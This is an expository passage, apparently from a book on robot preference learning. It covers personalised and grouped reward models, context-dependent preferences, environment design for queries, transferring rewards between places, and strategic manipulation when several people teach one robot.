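A robot may be able to serve each person without recovering the groups exactly, as long as it has a policy (a rule for how it acts) that suits each of them. In *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) start with a random set of candidate policies. Their algorithm shuffles the anonymous answers and goes through them one by one, dropping every candidate that disagrees with the current answer unless that would leave none. It keeps the remaining candidate, then reshuffles the answers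 and repeats the process to select more. It then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and starts again. When two answers conflict, the earlier one takes priority, so different shuffles can select policies that suit different people. A new user then answers a few queries, and the robot picks the policy that best fits their answers.

This avoids much of the identifiability problem, because the final choice uses several answers from one known person. In the left-and-right example, a set containing all four orders would serve both buildings. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two scripted groups, one preferring gentle movements and the other speed. It found good policies for each group and some reasonable compromises. The method has not been tested on the inconsistent answers that real robot users give, and the supporting theorem assumes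 answers without noise.

### A short description of each person

A household robot can usually record which answers came from the same user, which gives it more information than anonymous data would. But learning each person's reward from scratch would waste what other users have already taught it.

Poddar and colleagues use a personal latent, a short list of numbers that summarises what a person seems to want. One neural network, the encoder, takes several answers from the same person and produces a probability distribution over these numbers. A second network takes the numbers and a description of what the robot might do, and produces a reward. The researchers train both networks together on many people's answers, aiming to predict each person's choices accurately while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a standard bell curve. When a new user answers a few queries, the encoder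 estimates their latent, and the robot acts on the matching reward without retraining.

The researchers tested this in simulation. In one task, a mobile robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places the user preferred. In another, it tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects by function or by material. The robot succeeded more often with personal latents than with a pooled reward. In a maze task, the robot using the pooled reward went to the wrong goal. When the robot chose its queries by information gain, it adapted equally well with half as many queries. In a separate test with language models, the method still predicted preferences better than earlier methods when the researchers flipped 25% of a new user's answers. With 50% flipped, the answers contained no information, and the method did no better than pooling.

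The problem of scale came back during training because the network's rewards were much larger for some simulated users than for others, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data, so every score fell between 0 and 1. This is in effect a Borda count within one person's preferences, and it is harmless while each robot serves one user. If a company later averaged these scores across users, the earlier objection to giving everyone the same scale would apply.

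All the users in these experiments were synthetic, and the authors call the lack of realistic data from diverse people a key limitation. The encoder can also describe a new user only in terms it learned from earlier ones. If nobody in the training data used a wheelchair, a few answers from a wheelchair user may produce the latent of an able-bodied person who likes slow robots. The robot would then move at the right speed but might not leave her enough room to turn.

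### Sorting users into a few groups

A company can also use a handful of rewards instead of a separate one for each user. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a method called PREC, which sorts users into groups and trains one policy per group. They intend it for fairly simple machines that companies might soon sell in large numbers, such as exoskeletons and other mobility aids. Users label short pieces of robot movement as good or bad instead of comparing trajectories.

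PREC works in three steps:

1. It trains a shared encoder on everybody's trajectories without looking at the labels. The encoder turns each moment of movement into 128 numbers from which a second network can predict what happens next. PREC then freezes the encoder, so mistakes in people's labels can't distort it.
2. It gives each group its own reward model on top of the encoder, and assigns each user to the group whose model best explains that user's labels. It retrains the models on their new members and repeats the process eight times.
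3. It trains one policy on each group's reward, and each user gets the policy of their group.

PREC multiplies the probabilities that each group's model gives to a user's labels, and assigns the user to the group with the highest product. Suppose a user has labelled three pieces of movement. If one group's model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the products are 0.50 and 0.12, so the user joins the first group. Early on, a group may have only two or three members, and a model trained on so few people would mostly learn their quirks. PREC therefore also trains each group's model on the labels of everyone outside the group, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for members.

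Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated bodies that walk or run, using 30 scripted users. Each scripted user had weights on three features, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait, and called a movement good if its score exceeded 0.5. With 50 labels per user, the researchers checked how well the groups matched the true weights. The table gives silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when people are close to their own group and far from the next one:

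| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Group users by the movements they liked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Fit a neural network to each user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fit weights on the true features to each user, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC's lead is tiny, and a simpler method did better on one of the four bodies. PREC scores twice as high as another method when there are five groups, even though that method was given the true features. Methods that first fit a model to each user do worse because 50 labels are too few to fit a good one. PREC combines the labels of similar users while it is still grouping them.

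The researchers then compared how well the resulting policies served the 30 users, who each gave 50 or 100 labels. They measured average utility, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which corresponds to the Nash rule. Without label noise, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures for all four bodies. It beat a pooled reward, a separate reward for each user, and a version of Poddar and colleagues' method that Kim and colleagues adapted to good and bad labels. The ranking largely held when the researchers added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

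Even the better method left some users badly off. On the four-legged body, users had an average utility of 0.47 with PREC, but the worst-off 30% averaged only 0.17. (Both figures are averages over versions with two, three and five groups.)

These results involve no real people or physical robots, which the authors leave to future work. The scripts also avoided two difficulties that real users would bring. First, every scripted user had the same threshold for calling a movement good. A fussy person and an easygoing one with identical priorities would label the same movements differently, and PREC might put them in separate groups. Second, the scripts scored everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers could average utilities without asking whether they were comparable.

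### Whether a matching reward earns trust

These methods assume that people are better off with a robot that shares their reward. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, with 54 students playing a video game. The player leads a soldier through 40 buildings that may contain gunmen. Before each one, a software adviser, which the researchers treat as a robot, recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it takes about 15 seconds, but without it the soldier loses health if a gunman is there. Players have to trade health against time, and they differ in how much they care about each.

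Each participant played three missions with three versions of the adviser. One used fixed weights and assumed that the player shared them. Another learned the player's weights but used them only to predict the player's trust and choices. The third learned the player's weights and based its recommendations on them.

In the first experiment, with 30 participants, the adviser started from the average weights of earlier students. Trust was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 out of 1, and performance did not differ significantly. Participants were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their weights than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adopting version's small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

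In the second experiment, with 24 participants, the adviser started with no information about what people wanted. Trust averaged 0.65 for the version that adopted the player's weights and 0.42 for the fixed one. Participants followed the adaptive version's advice at about 36 of the 40 buildings, compared with 28 for the fixed version, and reported less frustration. They also thought they had performed better with the adaptive version, but their measured performance, which weighted health and time by each player's stated priorities, was not significantly higher (51.6 against 45.9). With so few participants and such varied scores, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

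A personal reward therefore improved on a poor guess but added little to a good average. The average was good partly because the participants were similar. They were all students at one university, mostly in their early twenties, and tended to put health first. A nursing home or a busy pavement has a much wider mix of people, so an average would probably fit many of them worse.

Trust is also an imperfect measure of whether a robot serves someone well. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, analyse the same 24 participants and suggest that the players had enough information to decide well whatever the adviser recommended. If so, the adviser that learned their weights gained trust mostly by agreeing with them. That made the game more pleasant but may not have helped them make better decisions.

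The same paper describes simulations in which a mismatch between the person's and the robot's weights reduced trust mainly when gunmen were common. When they were rare, trust stayed high despite the mismatch. The simulated people gained trust whenever the recommended action turned out better by their own weights, so the benefit of matching was partly built in. Even so, matching didn't help when an extremely cautious robot advised an extremely cautious person. The person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and most of the buildings turned out to be empty, so the caution looked like wasted time and trust was low.

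### The cost of a robot for every taste

A personal reward learned from too few labels can serve its owner worse than a shared one. In Kim and colleagues' tests on one simulated body, grouping users worked much better than learning separate rewards when each user gave between 10 and 50 labels. At 500 labels per user, separate rewards achieved the highest average utility and Nash score. Someone who labelled ten movements a day would need just over seven weeks to reach 500. The exact numbers will differ for other robots, but few owners would put up with weeks of questions.

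A designer could start each robot with the reward of a suitable group and adapt it to the user as answers come in. Bhat and colleagues' first experiment, with the 30 students, suggests that this would suit anyone who resembles the earlier users. Someone who doesn't would get the worst start and have to do the most teaching. The office worker with the stick, for example, would have a robot that moves too fast until it learned to slow down.

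Grouping also brings back some of the averaging that personal rewards were supposed to avoid, because everyone in a group shares one reward. In the earlier example of the building with one accessible route, 4.8% of the population depended on the ramp, which is one or two people among 30 users. An algorithm limited to three groups will probably put them with people who want something else, because it can fit more labels by splitting the majority.

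The cost of checking robots pushes companies towards fewer rewards, even when data are plentiful. Kim and colleagues point to medical powered exoskeletons, for which US regulations require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Doing this for three policies is expensive, and doing it for every patient would be impractical. PREC lets the deployer choose the number of policies. Instead of testing each policy, a manufacturer could also show that an exoskeleton is safe at any combination of speed and assistance within certain limits, and let each patient's reward vary inside them. This is easier with a few adjustable weights than with a neural network, whose behaviour between tested settings is harder to predict.

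Personal rewards also affect other people, and more data and easier testing would not fix that. In the corridor calculation, everyone could have their own speed, but in practice people also meet each other's robots. If the 80% who like speed have fast robots and the rest have slow ones, four out of five robots in the corridor will be fast. The frightened minority will have their own lunches delivered gently but will still end up against the wall when other people's robots pass. Personal rewards would also make things worse for pedestrians if each delivery robot learned only from its customer.

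One answer is to personalise only what mainly affects the user. A robot could learn which cupboard Ana uses for plates and how she likes to be handed a cup, but follow a common rule for its speed in shared corridors. This would keep much of the benefit of personalisation in a private kitchen but little in a hospital, where almost everything the robot does affects somebody else. It also wouldn't settle disputes between people who share one robot and want it to drive at different speeds, for example.

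Finally, some users want things that a robot shouldn't do. A customer in a hurry might reward a delivery robot for pushing through a crowd, and learning this preference accurately would make the robot more dangerous. A fixed limit seems clearly right here because the pedestrians never agreed to take the risk, and the customer's answers should not change the limit, however many they give.

Harm to the user is more difficult. Bhat and colleagues mention a rehabilitation robot that, like the exercise robot in the nursing home, has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against her long-term health. They also warn in their 2024 paper that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. But a rule that protects the patient from injury is much easier to justify than one that makes the robot keep pushing her, because she can still decide how hard to work. If the robot keeps pushing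 her, it is following somebody else's reward, and calling it personalised would be misleading.

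## The same person in different places and situations

A robot that serves only Ana will still meet situations that her answers did not cover. Suppose it asks her how fast to go down a corridor, and she chooses fast on Monday and slow on Tuesday. She may have made a mistake, which the rationality coefficient allows for. The corridor may have been empty on Monday and crowded on Tuesday, so the environment changed while her priorities stayed the same. She may have been in a hurry on Monday, and this context changed what she wanted. Or a colleague may have answered from her account on Tuesday, so the robot was learning from a different person.

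If the environment is all that changed, the robot should keep Ana's weights and apply them to the new corridor. If she was in a hurry, it needs two sets of weights and a way to tell which applies. If a colleague answered, the robot should not use that answer to learn her reward.

### One person, two corridors

Suppose the robot's two trips have these features, with speed first and clearance second:

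| | Fast trip | Slow trip |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.4, 1.0) |
| Crowded corridor | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.8) |

Ana's usual weights are (1, 2), and when she is in a hurry they are (2, 1). The rewards and her likely answers are then:

| Weights | Corridor | Reward: fast | Reward: slow | Picks fast, β = 1 | Picks fast, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), usual | Empty | 2.7 | 2.4 | 57% | 95% |
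| (1, 2), usual | Crowded | 1.3 | 2.0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| (2, 1), in a hurry | Empty | 2.7 | 1.8 | 71% | 99.99% |
| (2, 1), in a hurry | Crowded | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60% | 98% |

Ana's usual weights favour the fast trip in the empty corridor and the slow one in the crowded corridor, so a robot that has learned them can change speed without learning anything new. This works because the robot measures clearance, and the crowd reduces it. Being in a hurry doesn't change the speed or clearance of either trip, so the robot can't detect it from these features. Whether something counts as environment or context therefore depends partly on what the robot measures. If it measured only speed, a crowd would look like a change in what Ana wants.

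A robot that ignores context can badly misread a person with clear preferences. If Ana is in a hurry half the time and β is 10, she picks the slow trip in the crowded corridor 51% of the time. A single reward fitted to those answers would imply that she has almost no preference between the trips, although she has a strong one on any given day.

### Asking about places that aren't there

In the empty corridor, Ana will probably pick the fast trip whether or not she is in a hurry, so her answer does little to distinguish the two sets of weights. If the robot starts with both sets equally likely and β is 10, the query provides about 0.02 bits of information in the empty corridor and 0.93 bits in the crowded one. With β = 1, the figures are 0.015 and 0.05. A robot that learns only at night, when the corridors are empty, would therefore be poorly prepared for the lunchtime crowds.

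Asking more questions in the same place may not fix this. In the empty corridor, the fast trip has 0.5 more speed and 0.1 less clearance than the slow one, so it scores 0.3 higher under the weights (1, 2). It also scores 0.3 higher under the weights (0.6, 0), which give clearance no value. If these are the only two trips, both sets of weights produce the same pattern of answers, however often the robot asks. But in the crowded corridor, the robot would choose a different trip depending on which set it used.

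*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for noiseless feedback. The trajectories possible in one environment allow only certain combinations of feature differences. If another environment allows differences that no mixture of these can reproduce, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

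They also simulated a teacher that first picks informative environments and then picks feedback within them. In two maze-like worlds, comparisons from an average of six to eight well-chosen layouts were enough to teach rewards that worked almost perfectly in held-out layouts. The same amount of feedback drawn at random from the layouts left larger errors. In the world with lava, for instance, randomly drawn pairs of trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched. But this teacher already knew the correct reward and never made a mistake, so the experiment is evidence about which environments are worth asking about, not about how to learn what a real person wants. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose environments for demonstrations. They guarantee that the reward transfers at a rate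 that doesn't depend on the number of environments available.

A robot in an empty corridor can show Ana a simulated crowd. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied this idea to demonstrations, and CRED, the method Tung and colleagues used to change street surfaces, adapts it to queries. CRED runs one search inside another.

The inner search works within a fixed environment. It samples many sets of weights from the robot's current distribution, keeps a few that differ most in direction, and plans the best trajectory for each, as if those weights were the person's. It then scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain. In Ana's empty corridor, both sets of weights lead to the same fast trip, so the inner search finds no useful question to ask her.

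The outer search changes the environment. Testing every possible environment would take too long, so the search uses a statistical model to predict how informative each one would be, then tests those with high or uncertain predictions. For Ana, it could add people to the corridor until the best trips differ. She would then see the most informative pair of trips from the best environment it found.

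The first tests in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) used ten simulated users. In one test, the robot learned on a grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass and on imagined variations of it, then had to cross three unfamiliar grids. Its routes fell short of the best achievable reward by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for the best older method. On a real street map, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%, so there was little left to improve. Both searches seem to be needed, because adding environment design to an older method that didn't sample varied weights raised its shortfall on the street map from 0.6% to 3.5%.

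The 2026 version of CRED also learned rewards for a simulated lunar lander and for a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. The software varied the wind for the lander and moved the objects for the arm. The learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for street navigation, which took about 16 queries to converge. Picking environments at random usually did worse. One random method was competitive on the street task, partly because its trips didn't have to reach the destination and so varied more. But the 25 participants found its questions harder, rating their ease at 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for CRED.

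Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, since each query requires planning many trajectories in many environments. A more basic limitation is that the 2025 paper assumes the robot knows the relevant features and the person's true reward is the same everywhere. The simulated users fit this assumption by design, and the human participants had an assigned aim. CRED can therefore work out what Ana's usual weights imply for a crowded corridor, but it cannot discover that crowds put her in a different mood.

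### A written reward as evidence

The idea that a reward is tied to the environment it came from is older than CRED. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to rewards that engineers write by hand. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she writes a reward that achieves this on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives straight into it. The missing penalty isn't evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava, because her tests contained no lava and the robot would have behaved the same way in them whatever the penalty.

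They therefore treat the written reward as an observation about the true one, with its own model of how designers make choices:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

Suppose the office robot's designers tested it only in empty corridors and wrote down the weights (2, 1). The weights (1, 2) would have produced the same fast trip there. If those are the only candidates, the designers were equally likely to write (2, 1) whichever pair was correct, so the robot should still give each pair a probability of one half. A robot that took the written weights literally would speed through the crowd.

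Hadfield-Menell and colleagues account for this uncertainty by having the robot choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case score. In the crowded corridor, the fast trip scores 2.0 under one set of weights and 1.3 under the other, while the slow trip scores 1.6 and 2.0. The robot slows down because the slow trip's worst score, 1.6, is higher than the fast trip's, 1.3.

However, this depends on which behaviour the designers choose as the safe default, with a reward of zero. If they measure each reward relative to the fast trip, the slow trip is 0.4 worse under one set of weights and 0.7 better under the other, so the cautious choice is now to go fast. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, measuring rewards against typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. In this example, typical behaviour would be a fast trip down an empty corridor, and the robot would again slow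 down in the crowd.

In simulation, their robot avoided lava that the designer had not considered, even when it had no feature for lava and had to rely on raw observations. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on software that first sorted each square into one of the known terrains. The robot's candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw observations, which poorly matched behaviour planned on sorted terrain, so the robot had more difficulty estimating its own uncertainty. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution.

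Testing a reward in more places helps but doesn't guarantee success. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that several rewards can produce the best behaviour in every training environment, while only some of them work well in new ones. A robot also needs to record the situation in which a person answers a query. If Ana picks the fast trip in an empty corridor and the robot records only "Ana prefers fast", it loses the fact that the corridor was empty, which it will need when the corridor is crowded at lunchtime.

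### When the situation changes what matters

A person's preferences may seem to change between situations when they have stayed the same. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. Its owner wants the arm to stay away from the stove when the stove is hot, but doesn't care how close it gets when the stove is off. Her concern for safety hasn't changed, but distance from the stove matters more for safety when the stove is hot.

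Their method learns a "calibrated" version of each feature, which depends on both the original feature and the rest of the scene:

R = w1 × (stove distance, adjusted for the scene) + w2 × (laptop distance, adjusted for the scene) + …

To learn the adjustment, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary queries. If the adjustment only multiplies a feature by a number, multiplying the feature's weight by that number instead would give the same reward. But adjusting the feature lets the robot reuse what it has learned about stoves in another task, where the weights may be different.

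In simulations, the method needed about a tenth as many preference queries as the methods it was compared with to reach the same accuracy, not counting the 100 or 300 queries used to train each method beforehand. In scenes that varied continuously, it sometimes failed to learn that a feature, such as the distance from a stove that is off, was irrelevant.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people teach the system their own preferences for how a robot arm should carry a utensil. Participants said the adjusted features matched their preferences better than the unadjusted ones, and their ratings levelled off after about 50 queries per feature. For how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, six participants shared one general pattern, while the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had their own. People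 can therefore differ in how a situation changes what they want, even when they agree in ordinary circumstances. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single rule for how context changes preferences would misrepresent many people.

A robot can measure how hot a stove is, but it can't sense whether Ana has a meeting in two minutes, so the simplest solution is for her to tell it. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a single reward function that takes the person's spoken or written command as input, so that "I'm in a hurry" could change the reward without a new round of queries. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a home robot that remembers preferences between conversations. When users changed what they wanted in a sandwich, it followed the new preferences correctly in 20 of 24 subtasks. Knowing where a preference applies is harder than remembering it. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark for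 models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, models could learn individual preferences with further training, but applying those preferences to new layouts and tasks remained difficult.

How a robot should move around pedestrians can depend on whether they are in a hurry. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer for 600 fictional pedestrians who meet a robot, and turned the answers into simulated movements. They then gave 202 of these pedestrians a deadline and changed nothing else about them. The robot either reacted late, gave way early or adjusted together with the pedestrian. In pairwise comparisons of these strategies, the deadline reversed the order by average pedestrian delay in 22.4% of cases and the order by robot travel time in 8.6%. Giving way early delayed pedestrians more when they had a deadline than when they did not.

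No real pedestrians took part, so these percentages don't estimate what would happen on a street. But they suggest that a delivery company could overlook how context affects bystanders if it tracked only its delivery times.

### Other homes and other countries

So far the teacher and the user have been the same person, but companies will often train a robot in one place and sell it in another. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) reviews evidence that this is risky. In one experiment it cites, participants from the United States and China differed in how much initiative they wanted a robot to take. Robots also tend to reflect their makers' assumptions about social roles and how close to stand.

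The same review cites a study in which people's individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how readily they would include robots socially. A separate reward for each country would still be a pooled reward, with all the problems of averaging over people who disagree. It might also be worse than a general reward for a person whose values differ from those of most of their compatriots.

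*SensHRPS* (2025) reports that the distance people like to keep from a robot varies with its size, direction of movement, facial expressions and social role. A distance learned with a knee-high delivery robot may therefore be wrong for a taller model, even with the same people in the same corridor.

Other preferences probably transfer well. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that some household objects are kept in similar places in most homes, while others move around depending on the residents and what they are doing. A robot could rely on shared patterns for the first group and learn each household's habits only for the second. This is a sensible way to save people's time, but someone still has to find out which preferences are widely shared, using a sample that includes people like the new users.

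Suppose a company trains an exercise robot on the answers of residents in one nursing home and then sells it to a second. The company needs a justification for applying those answers to people who never gave them. It might say that the new residents want the same things, but it is guessing unless it has tested this by putting some of the same queries to them. Even if the guess is correct, the company still needs their permission, just as a neighbour who rightly thinks you would lend him your car should still ask before he takes it.

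Still, a robot has to do something on its first day, and people live with many defaults they were never consulted about, such as how fast lift doors close. Transfer seems acceptable as a starting point when a wrong guess does little harm and the people affected can notice and correct it. That could justify a default volume for the robot's voice, but it is a much weaker justification for a default for how hard the robot pushes a frail resident's leg, because she might discover the mistake by getting hurt.

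The more confident the robot is when it arrives somewhere new, the harder it is for people there to correct it. Suppose the office robot moves to a new building and assigns 99% probability to people having weights (2, 1), but its new user has weights (1, 2). With β = 1, she would have to answer about 32 queries about the crowded corridor, on average, before the robot assigned her true weights the higher probability. If it had arrived with 90% instead, she would have to answer about 15. Designers can reduce this number by making the robot rely less on answers from elsewhere, but then people whom the old reward would have suited have to answer more questions. That trade-off seems fair where mistakes are serious, since otherwise the people least like the original teachers do most of the correcting. Bystanders in the new place usually can't correct the robot at all, so they need protection that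 doesn't depend on their answers.

### Whether an imagined answer counts

Asking Ana herself avoids some of these problems, but if she has only seen the crowded corridor in a simulation, she may be wrong about how she would feel in it. Her answers may also depend on how the robot presents the scene. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people answer the same 25 queries about a robot moving near a person, once in virtual reality and once in each of two kinds of video. The interface affected how consistent people's preferences were and how the robot behaved after learning from them. Participants were more confident in their answers in virtual reality, which is a reason to prefer it, but their confidence doesn't show that those answers were more accurate.

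People can also behave differently with virtual robots than with real ones. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 people who guarded servers with the help of robots, half of them in real buildings and half in an on-screen copy. The two groups reported different workloads, used different strategies and trusted the robots in different ways. The paper also cites a study in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, and another in which such differences shrank over time. If people generally let real robots come closer, clearances learned in virtual reality would tend to be too large, which is safer than too small. In economics, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which people's choices between hypothetical gambles differed substantially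 from their choices between gambles that paid out.

CRED looks for informative scenes, which may be unlikely ones. This does no harm if Ana's reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. Otherwise, weights fitted to her answers about unusual scenes may poorly predict her preferences in ordinary corridors. A designer could check this by setting aside a few queries about places where the robot will work and testing the learned reward on them.

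Whether Ana's answer should bind the robot is a separate question from how good it is as evidence. If she was predicting what she would like, her answer is evidence, and what she says in the real corridor should normally override it. If she was giving an instruction for later, it may deserve to stand even when she feels differently. For example, the nursing-home patient might say on Monday, "Encourage me to do 20 minutes on Thursday, even if I complain." But a person who picks one of two animations hasn't given such an instruction unless she knew that the robot would treat her choice that way. And even if the patient has clearly told the robot to encourage her, she should still be able to end the session on Thursday.

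Answers about imagined situations matter most when the robot can't ask at the time. A robot that has to swerve in half a second can't ask Ana what she prefers, and it would be wrong to stage a near-collision to find out. Her considered answer about a simulated near-collision may be the best evidence available, and better than the designers' assumptions. It could reasonably determine how close the robot comes to Ana, but not how close it comes to other people in the corridor, who would bear the risk and weren't shown the simulation.

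## When people who share a robot disagree

Learning a separate reward for each person does not help when a robot must choose a single action that affects several people who disagree. The office robot can keep only one distance as it passes two colleagues, and an exercise robot in the middle of a session must either continue or stop, so someone will get less than they wanted. People who know this have a reason to adjust what they tell the robot to get their way, a reason they did not have when the robot served only them.

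### Several people, one robot

An assistance game is a model of a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing in advance what that reward is. With one person, both sides want the same thing, so the person gains by teaching as clearly as possible. Fickinger and colleagues define a multi-principal assistance game, in which the robot acts for N people and each has a private reward function, R. In the version they analyse, everyone first gives a demonstration, and the robot then tries to choose the best trajectory, τ, for the group:

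robot's aim = the τ that maximises W(R₁(τ), R₂(τ), …, R_N(τ))

W is a social welfare function, which in their analysis is the sum. But each person wants the τ that maximises their own R, and picks a demonstration accordingly.

Say two colleagues share an office robot. He wants it to pass at a clearance of 0.2, she wants 0.8, and the robot averages the clearances they show it. If both show it what they want, it settles on 0.5. If she instead shows it the maximum, 1.0, it settles on 0.6, which is closer to what she wants and further from what he wants.

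He can retaliate by showing 0, which brings the robot back to 0.5. Their exaggerations then cancel out, but the robot has learned the wrong preference for each of them. If he later changes jobs, it will keep a distance of 1.0 from her, although she wanted 0.8.

Exaggeration doesn't always cancel out. If he wants 0.2 and she wants 0.4, the average is 0.3 when both demonstrate honestly. She can raise it to 0.4 by showing 0.6. If he then drops to 0, the lowest value on the scale, she can show 0.8 and still get 0.4. Each person has less influence in a larger group. Among ten people, moving one demonstration from 0.8 to 1.0 shifts the average by only 0.02.

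A common method of learning from demonstrations works much like this average. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to everyone's demonstrations at once. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the resulting robot's expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations. A person who knows what the others showed can therefore calculate what to show:

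features to show = N × features wanted − total of the others' features

For the woman who wants 0.8, this gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is off the scale, so she shows 1.0. With many features and many steps, finding the closest possible demonstration is a least-squares problem. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can solve it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. We therefore can't rely on a profitable lie taking too long to find.

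Their solver found such lies quickly in a small simulated grid. Whether a teacher gained by lying depended on who else was teaching. In an earlier version of the experiment, the honest demonstration was best alongside one partner but not another. People in a corridor would hardly need a solver to think of asking for more than they want.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Averages are easy to manipulate, and a cleverer rule would not fully solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a procedure always gives every person a best report, whatever the others report, then either one person decides alone or only two outcomes are possible. In 1978 he extended this to procedures that involve chance, showing that any that meet the same condition must be lotteries over procedures that either have only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose from a menu. Fickinger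 and colleagues apply the theorem to robots, treating demonstrations as the reports and trajectories as the outcomes.

A robot that doesn't use chance therefore cannot choose among three or more trajectories, let more than one person influence the choice, and also guarantee that nobody ever gains by misleading it. It can still hold a majority vote between two trajectories, such as a fast one and a slow one. A robot that uses chance has two more options. It can pick two trajectories at random and hold a majority vote between them, or it can pick one person at random and do what that person wants. Neither gives anyone a reason to lie, but the random pair may leave out the trajectory that suits the group best, and picking one person ignores everyone else. The theorem shows that under any other kind of procedure somebody could gain by lying in some situation, not that people will often lie. That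 person would still need a good guess about what the others will report.

The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences. If everyone has one favourite clearance and likes others less the further they are from it, the robot can safely use the median. With favourites of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the median is 0.5, and it stays there even if the third person exaggerates and shows 1.0. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that this helps with many real tasks, because rewards often have several peaks. Someone who is unsteady on her feet might want the robot close enough to hold on to or well out of the way, and dislike everything in between.

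### When a misleading demonstration has a cost

Their own remedy is to learn from things that people do for their own sake. A person who shows the robot a route by carrying her own lunch along it has to put up with that route. Her total reward is then:

c × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

Here c is how much the demonstration matters to the person giving it, relative to the robot's later behaviour. In the simplest case, a demonstration is one action and people's scores are whole numbers from 0 to M. An honest demonstration is then always best for her if c is greater than M, because she loses at least c points by misleading the robot and can gain at most M from its later behaviour.

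A smaller c still helps, as an example with three voters and three routes shows. The route with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values routes A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for B and the other for C. If the first voter chooses A, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she chooses B, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she votes for B even though she prefers A.

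Now suppose that voting for a route means taking it herself once, and that this matters as much to her as the robot's later choice. A vote for A is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and a vote for B is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues considered every way of dividing one point of value among three options. The best vote depends on how others vote for 1/9 of these preferences, down from 1/3. These are shares of possible preferences, so they don't predict how many real voters would be honest.

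In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It learned from its users, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such comments.

The remedy works less well for robots than the voting example suggests. In the simulated grid, the strategic person became honest only when c was above about 100. Most robots are at the other extreme, because a person teaches them for a few minutes and they then act for months. Honest demonstrations can also mislead. Basu and colleagues found that passengers preferred a more cautious driving style than their own.

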